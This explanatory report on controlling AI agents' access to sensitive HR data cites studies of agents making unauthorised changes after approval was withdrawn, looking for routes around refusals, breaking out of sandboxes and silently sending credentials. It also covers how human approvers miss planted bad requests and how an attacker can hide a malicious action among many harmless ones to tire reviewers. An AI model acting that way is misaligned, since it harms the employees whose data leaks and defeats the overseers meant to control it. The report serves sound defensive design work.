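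Without a signal, four of the models made unauthorised changes in 25 to 34 of their 36 runs. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of 22 runs, as its provider refused the other requests. The models' tools partly explain these results, because they couldn't show that someone had withdrawn an approval. But the tools could show 14 of the other changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still wrongly went ahead in 8 of those and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

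A notice that approval had been withdrawn helped a great deal. With it, Fable and Sonnet made no unauthorised changes and GPT made one, while two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, made 10 and 15. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT checked in 34 of its 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes, whereas Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22. A company could sensibly notify its agents when HR withdraws an approval, because it can't count on them to check.

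It is more reliable for the service itself to check the approval. In a second experiment, agents fixed a bug, tested the repair and published the code. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, it accepted all 12 unauthorised publications from GPT, Fable and Sonnet. When it also checked the approval, it accepted none of these, but still accepted all 12 publications in runs where the approval stood. This result follows from the design, because the service enforced the same rule that defined "unauthorised". The test results are more informative. All the unauthorised code passed its tests, so a company that measured only finished work would have counted all of those runs as successes.

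The extra check adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authorisation check, to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

These experiments cover changes to data, and the guarantee explicitly excludes information that an agent has already disclosed. For a read, the HR system therefore has to check the approval immediately before it releases the totals. If HR records approvals in a separate system, that system can issue a single-use reservation that expires quickly. However, the database may honour a reservation until it expires, even if HR has since withdrawn the approval. Having reservations expire within a few seconds would keep that period short.

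A check can also be too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to one version of a whole ticket, and the system refused some changes because someone had edited a field the agent never used. HR staff add absences every day, so an approval for one version of the whole file might lapse before the agent could use it. Linking the approval to the query and the definitions of the columns the query uses would be better.

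### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal often leads an agent to try something else. In the publishing experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet were refused 12 times in total after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. In 11 cases the agent instead published to a test environment, which the instructions had named as the fallback and for which it had separate permission. In the other case it stopped. In the service tasks, each model had 42 runs with a legitimate way forward. GPT found it in 30, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

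When HR refuses a request, it should name a permitted alternative, for example "Refused; weekly totals by team are available." If the reply is only "Refused", the agent is left to search for another source.

When HR refuses a request, it also needs to make clear whether it is rejecting one action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' permission requests, and they recommend that permission systems make this distinction. If HR only refuses to let the agent open the absence file, the agent could reasonably try to work out from the ticket archive who was away. To rule that out, HR would have to forbid the agent from identifying absent employees from any source. The gateway can enforce a ban on the file, but a ban on the approach depends partly on the agent following an instruction,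 which is another reason to remove the names from the tickets.

Agents may also look for ways around the controls themselves. However, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Anthropic's November tests of whether models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox, the closed environment they run in.

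### Repeated and split requests

An agent can ask again as often as its software allows, and a reviewer who refused at ten o'clock may give in by noon. Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that an agent spends to obtain extra access, with a price that rises after every request, including refused ones. With the settings in their example, the multiplier is

*h* = 1 + 0.25 × (2^(−*m*₁/30) + 2^(−*m*₂/30) + …),

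where *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the minutes since each earlier request. Four requests in quick succession roughly double the price of the fifth. If the agent then waits half an hour, the surcharge halves. Helper agents share the budget of the agent that created them, so passing the request to a helper doesn't reset the price.

Splitting a request doesn't reduce the total deducted from the agent's budget either, because each deduction depends on all the access the agent holds at the time. The deduction also rises as the agent gets closer to a combination that exceeds the organisation's ceiling, such as sensitive data, text from outsiders and a channel to the outside. If the agent has one of the three, the deduction for extra access is 1.5 times the base amount, and if it has two, the deduction is 3 times the base amount. The system refuses the third however much budget remains.

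Those properties stay with the session after the permission ends. If the billing agent reads customers' tickets in the morning and named absence records at noon, it can't get permission to email customers in the afternoon, even though its access to the records has expired. The rule would also block some harmless work, such as replying to an unrelated complaint in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues have illustrated the scheme with a short simulation but haven't tested it on real agents, which may ignore the prices.

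Price limits can slow a flood of requests, but they don't detect when two harmless datasets reveal something sensitive together. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of access controls and found none that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task justifies. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that partly addresses this by tracking what went into each file. Meanwhile, HR should check the shared record for the manager's question, and that record should include refusals. If the agent asked for names last week and now wants absence counts for a team of three, HR should treat that as the same request.

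Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Even if HR has released the weekly totals five times, the system shouldn't automatically turn that into a rule.

### What remains after access ends

When the two hours are up, the permission system withdraws the credential. The withdrawal may not take effect immediately, and a query already running will usually finish. Parkinson and colleagues want developers to measure this delay, since the agent could use all its access until the withdrawal takes effect.

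The totals the agent has read may remain in its working context, its long-term memory, temporary files, the contexts of any helper agents, and the finished report. A later task could use them without making a new request, so the HR gateway couldn't block this. The company can reduce the problem by giving the task its own session, turning off long-term memory, and deleting the context and temporary files when the report is finished. It can't delete a copy that the agent has sent to a system outside the company's control.

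HR should therefore decide as if the agent and everyone who receives its report will keep the data permanently. On that basis, HR can readily approve access to weekly totals but should refuse access to a list of employees' diagnoses, even if the permission would last only two minutes. Parkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about access that could cause irreversible harm, and would either ban it or require approval for each use.

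The process ends with a record of what happened, which the UT Austin lecture calls a receipt. The lecture tells programmers to check it against the systems involved, because "the agent's own report is not evidence". For the weekly totals, the HR system should record who approved the query, when the agent ran it, which columns it used and how many rows it returned. The permission system can add when access ended and where the report went. Surapani and colleagues would link each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, which makes later tampering detectable.

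They also warn that an audit trail can itself contain health records. The log should therefore record that a query used the column of reasons for absence, but it should not copy the reasons. Otherwise an auditor could read the diagnoses that HR kept from the agent.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Some requests can't wait for a reviewer. Hospitals handle these with "break-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual arrangement, in which a clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but has to give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Reviewing afterwards makes sense here because a patient may die while a doctor waits for permission.

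Exceptions to access limits can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. The hospital gave staff access according to their roles and let them override the limits when their needs didn't follow the expected pattern. This is close to the problem of an agent that needs data outside its original design. The researchers found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the reasons staff gave so uninformative, that checking it for misuse was not feasible.

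*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites research in Norway which found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The 12,298 people who did so were about 45% of the system's users. Self-authorisation was so common that the hospital could no longer use it to pick out unusual access. The figures don't show that staff misused the records, since many probably had good clinical reasons that the normal rules didn't allow for. Sweden's data protection authority, in IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, expects all care providers to follow up their logs systematically, but that is realistic only if the exceptions are few enough for someone to examine.

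An agent with the same power would probably make matters worse, because it could override the rules hundreds of times a day and write a well-phrased reason each time. If a company needs an emergency route at all, only a named person should be able to open it. The UT Austin lecture calls for stronger proof of identity on this route than on the normal one, along with logging and a review afterwards. A rise in billing complaints is not an emergency, so the support manager shouldn't be able to use this route for the absence file. If staff start using the emergency route every week, the company should find out which ordinary requests its normal process fails to handle.

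## Do human approvers notice bad requests?

In nearly every arrangement described so far, a person reads and decides on at least the difficult requests. This protects the data only if that person notices bad requests.

### What an approval rate can show

Most companies could easily find out what share of requests their approvers allow, but that share is a poor measure of how well approvers notice bad requests. If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect approver allows 98%, so a rate that high is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Suppose two approvers each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, and both allow 97%. One could refuse all 20 bad requests and 10 good ones by mistake, while the other refuses 30 at random, which on average stops fewer than one bad request.

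Hospitals have the same difficulty with prescribing software. Doctors override many of its drug-safety warnings, often with good reason, so the override rate alone does not show how many warnings they misjudged.

Planted requests are a much better test of whether reviewers notice bad requests. A researcher adds a request known to be bad to the ordinary stream and counts how many reviewers stop it. The researcher must also measure how many good requests the same reviewers approve, because a reviewer who refuses everything will stop every planted request.

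### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking reflexively, but it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate is also consistent with careful review. Users also seem to find the prompts a burden. About 62% have turned them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

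Anthropic also tested approvers with a planted request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

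Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the drop, but it can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

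Anthropic's counts also show that these testers would have added little to the model's review. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands the model missed (about 5%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have stopped about 16. Together, the testers and the model would have blocked 943 commands, raising the share blocked by only half a percentage point over the model alone.

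This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer protecting a year's work would presumably check more carefully. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and real bad requests are often less obvious.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if they review carefully, but most of the testers evidently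 did not.

### How far a command resembles a data request

Like a permission prompt for a command, a request for data interrupts someone who is doing something else, usually turns out to be routine, and ends in a yes or a no.

The data request is harder to judge from its wording. A programmer can often see that a command will delete a directory, but "read absence file" doesn't show that the file contains diagnoses or that a billing manager will receive the results. The request may still be easier to judge if it goes to the head of HR, who isn't waiting for the agent's answer and would have to explain a leak. The testers, by contrast, were approving steps in their own work.

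People tend to treat read-only access as harmless. When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners which permissions they were more willing to grant, 98.1% named read-only access. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A request to open the absence file is both read-only and sensitive, so approval may well depend on whether the approver sees "read-only" or "sensitive" first.

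Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, studied disclosure, which is closer to approving access to data. They gave 300 people in the United States one of six everyday writing tasks each, such as replying to a message from their mother about work. Each person wrote a reply, then compared it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive information, such as confidential details about their employer. The survey did not mention privacy until they had chosen.

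Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's draft sent it, and to 55% if those who liked both sent it too. The participants, not Zhang and colleagues, later rated which details were harmful.

Only 28.3% of participants chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others talked about tone or wording. They were judging the quality of the message, and nobody had asked them whether it revealed too much. The study used models that are now old, and it concerned sending information rather than obtaining it. Still, a support manager who sees a promising explanation for a rise in complaints could easily make the same mistake.

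### Yan's experiment with everyday requests

Yan, whose test of automatic tool labels was described earlier, also ran an experiment on approvals. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant as it handled a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

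One group of 34 people decided on every action. Another group of 44 decided on ten actions, after a model had allowed the other eight in advance. The remaining 35 first set their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and then answered the prompts their rules produced.

| | Person decides every action | Model screens first | User writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
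| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approved reading bank transactions, when asked | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Approved reading private messages, when asked | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

The people who wrote rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Because they mostly chose "ask", their rules decided few actions in advance, and they then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back to them.

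The figures for private data in the last column leave out the ten people whose rule was "never" and the two whose rule was "allow". Among all 35 people, the assistant read the bank transactions of 17 and the private messages of 19. That is about half, compared with about a third among those who decided every action.

Fatigue probably had little effect on these results. The whole day involved at most 18 decisions, and people who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each. The model-screened group saw far fewer prompts, and seven of their ten prompts were overreach. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who saw every action.

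Participants more likely approved the actions because they seemed helpful. Of the 34 people who decided everything, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant would regret it, and someone who approves a lounge pass may simply want one. That choice is fair when it involves the participant's own money or messages. But a support manager who approves access to the absence file because it would be useful is making that kind of choice with information about other people's illnesses.

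In the same experiment, the model escalated all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. If the system had refused everything the model escalated, it would have blocked all the overreach and lost three necessary actions. Asking people instead let through 97% of the necessary actions, but also 46% of the overreach. In this case, human approvers were better at allowing necessary actions than at stopping overreach. However, the model made only one set of decisions about one scripted day, so it might do much worse elsewhere.

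### What a second approver adds

An obvious response is to require two people to approve each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having another person review consequential actions. Yan's data gives a rough idea of what that would achieve.

The people who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). If a second, similar person made independent mistakes, both would approve an overreaching action about 16% of the time (0.403²).

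That is too optimistic, because some bad requests look good to nearly everyone. If *pᵢ* is the share of people who approved action *i*, two randomly chosen people both approve it with probability *pᵢ*², and the average over the seven actions is

(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₇²) / 7 ≈ 0.20.

So about 20% of overreach would pass, rather than 16%. Most of the difference comes from the airport call, which would pass two reviewers 78% of the time, compared with about 12% for reading bank transactions.

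Requiring two independent approvers would halve the overreach that gets through, but it would also block more necessary actions. People who decided every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. With two approvers, that would fall to about 89%, so roughly one necessary action in nine would be refused instead of one in seventeen. The company would also pay for twice as much review. The calculation assumes that neither person relaxes because the other is also checking, which Yan didn't test.

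The second approver should therefore judge the request on different grounds from the first. Two support managers may both find the absence file useful, but the head of HR would have a reason to refuse the request.

### Confidence, habit and missing information

People describe themselves as more careful reviewers than the planted tests suggest. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers recruited respondents largely through professional contacts and social media, so these percentages may not hold for software practitioners generally.

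Approvers' confidence is also not a very reliable guide to whether they have noticed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was either correct, defective in a way that failed the automatic checks, or defective in a way that passed them. Participants readily spotted the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the defects that passed the checks while remaining highly confident, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

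A bad data request will probably also cause no visible failure. The agent gets the file, the report arrives, and nothing breaks. An approver who learns only from visible failures would conclude that the approval was fine.

The best long-term evidence on habit comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers over seven months and 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

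The agents' code may have been getting better, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, so they can't rule this out. They think habit is the better explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to show the largest drop in comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Even at the end, they approved far less than 97% of the agents' code, perhaps because reviewing it was their task rather than an interruption to it.

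Sometimes approvers never see a request, or see too little to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Some cases involved both problems.

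These figures are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The collection probably also underrepresents improper reading, since people notice when an agent deletes their files but may never learn that it has read a password. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user found out, the user never did. Those cases typically involved an agent silently sending credentials to someone else.

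Security researchers knew about inattentive approval long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite 2012 work showing that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed phone apps, and a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs with little thought. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) repeats the claim that more than 90% of people click through browser security warnings. But a large field study of these warnings, which Hossain and colleagues also cite, found that their effect depends strongly on design, so the click-through rate isn't fixed at 90%.

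Managers may also miss bad permissions in periodic access reviews, where they confirm or remove each existing permission on a list. The studies of agent approvals don't provide sound evidence on these reviews either way. A manager who confirms 200 permissions in an afternoon seems likely to stop reading them, but one who does this only twice a year may take it more seriously than a prompt every minute. Like an approval rate, the share of permissions confirmed doesn't show whether managers notice the bad ones. A company could test this by adding a few unjustified permissions to the list, without activating them, and counting how many the manager removes.

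### The cost of reading every request

Agents can easily generate more requests than people can review carefully. Suppose a company runs 300 agents, each of which makes four requests a day for data outside its original design. If each request takes three minutes to review, the 1,200 requests would take 60 hours a day, or six hours for each of ten reviewers.

The experiments suggest that many people would decide much faster than that.

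| Time per request | Where the time comes from | Hours for 1,200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Yan's participants who decided every action | 2.6 |
| 16 seconds | Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt | 5.4 |
| 33 seconds | Hossain and colleagues' best screen | 11.1 |
| 3 minutes | Assumed time for a careful review | 60.0 |

One employee working eight hours without a break would have 24 seconds per request. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study spent about that long on the screen that gave only an action's exact details, and they approved 43% of harmful requests there. They found the more informative screens considerably more demanding, with an average score on a standard workload questionnaire of 27 for the shortest prompt and 43 for the best screen.

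Reviewing is even harder when bad requests are rare. If 2% of the 1,200 requests are bad, reviewers see 24 bad ones a day. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about three of them. Reviewers who did as well as the participants using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would stop about 18, but they would also refuse about 167 of the 1,176 good requests. Only about one refusal in ten would be correct, and business managers would soon demand a more lenient process. Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, so reviewers who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer requests, both good and bad.

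In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if reviewers tire. The simulated system scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the system then allowed some dangerous actions without review.

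The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so neither percentage is a forecast. It does show that an extra request can do harm even when the reviewer answers it correctly, because it uses up attention that a later request may need.

Turan also used it to model an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A compromised agent could try the same thing by requesting dozens of harmless reports before it requests the absence file.

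### Fewer prompts

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers against sending every agent action to a person, because reviewers tire and start approving requests automatically. It recommends pausing agents only for decisions where human judgement would change the outcome. According to The Next Web, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine argues that human review of agents fails quickly, though this is his professional opinion and not a measurement.

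Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined ask for human approval while the agent works, but some vendors are moving away from this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a separate agent, not the user, approves or denies actions that reach outside the coding agent's restricted environment.

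The time saved is reason enough for data owners to write rules. In the example above, if their rules settled 90% of the requests, 120 would remain, and reviewing those at three minutes each would take six hours. One person could manage that, or a dozen data owners could share it at half an hour each.

Showing people fewer prompts would not make them good at spotting bad requests. Even before they had seen many prompts, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands, and Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with eighteen. Fewer prompts give a reviewer time to look properly, but the reviewer still needs to know what the agent was asked to do and where the data will go, and needs a reason to care about the people the data is about.

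According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This can be sensible for coding, because a developer can usually undo an edit. It works badly for sensitive data, because an agent may have read the whole absence file before anyone interrupts it.

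### Approving whole plans

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user cares about, and it arrives before the user gets impatient for a result.

But the 39% is open to the same objection as the 97%. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design or forgot to mention something, and nobody has reported how many dangerous plans they approve. A test with deliberately planted dangerous plans would settle this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they could correct them. Having users approve plans could therefore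 prevent some bad requests without making users better at noticing the rest.

Plans can also omit out-of-design data that the agent later seeks. The billing-support agent's original plan would not have mentioned absence records, because the agent had not yet identified a possible staff shortage. Plan approval helps only if the agent has to submit a revised plan when it seeks access to a new source. The revised plan should go to HR as well as the support manager.

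### Rotation and limits on workload

Yu and colleagues recommend checking long runs of approvals and rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of an agent's requests. They didn't test either measure. Rotation is easy for code because several engineers can review the same project. It is harder for the absence file because few people know enough to decide, but the head of HR and a deputy could take turns.

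A long run of approvals should prompt a check, but it isn't evidence of carelessness. If 2% of requests are bad, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that 50 in a row are all good, and a perfect reviewer would approve every one. Someone else should reread a sample from the run to see whether the reviewer should have refused any.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load based on how risky the requests are. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is a better design than a target for response times alone, which reviewers can meet by reading less. The company would have to set the limit from its own measurements, since Turan's figure of 25 reviews is only an assumption.

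### Planted requests as a routine check

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends regularly planting known-bad items among real requests and tracking how many the reviewers catch. This is the only available remedy that lets a company check whether the others are working. It is particularly useful after a change to the approval screen. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Reviewers who say they like a new screen may therefore be no better at catching bad requests with it.

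A planted request for the absence file should look like one the billing-support agent might send. It could ask for names and reasons when the manager's question needs only weekly totals, or it could cite a customer's complaint as proof that HR had already agreed. The gateway must release nothing even if HR approves, just as Anthropic's vendor changed only the text that testers saw. The company should also record how many good requests HR approves in the same period, because a department that fears failing the test can pass it by refusing every request.

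A few planted bad requests are not enough to measure a reviewer's accuracy well. A reviewer who catches 70% of bad requests would catch at least eight out of ten planted ones about 38% of the time, and could look nearly as good as a reviewer who catches 90%. Planting one request a week would give about 50 results in a year, which would be enough to identify a reviewer who misses half of them but not to rank two good reviewers.

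If HR keeps approving planted requests for the medical reasons column, telling its staff to read more carefully is unlikely to help much. The company should bar agents from that column altogether, because the gateway can enforce the ban even when staff are too busy to read the requests.
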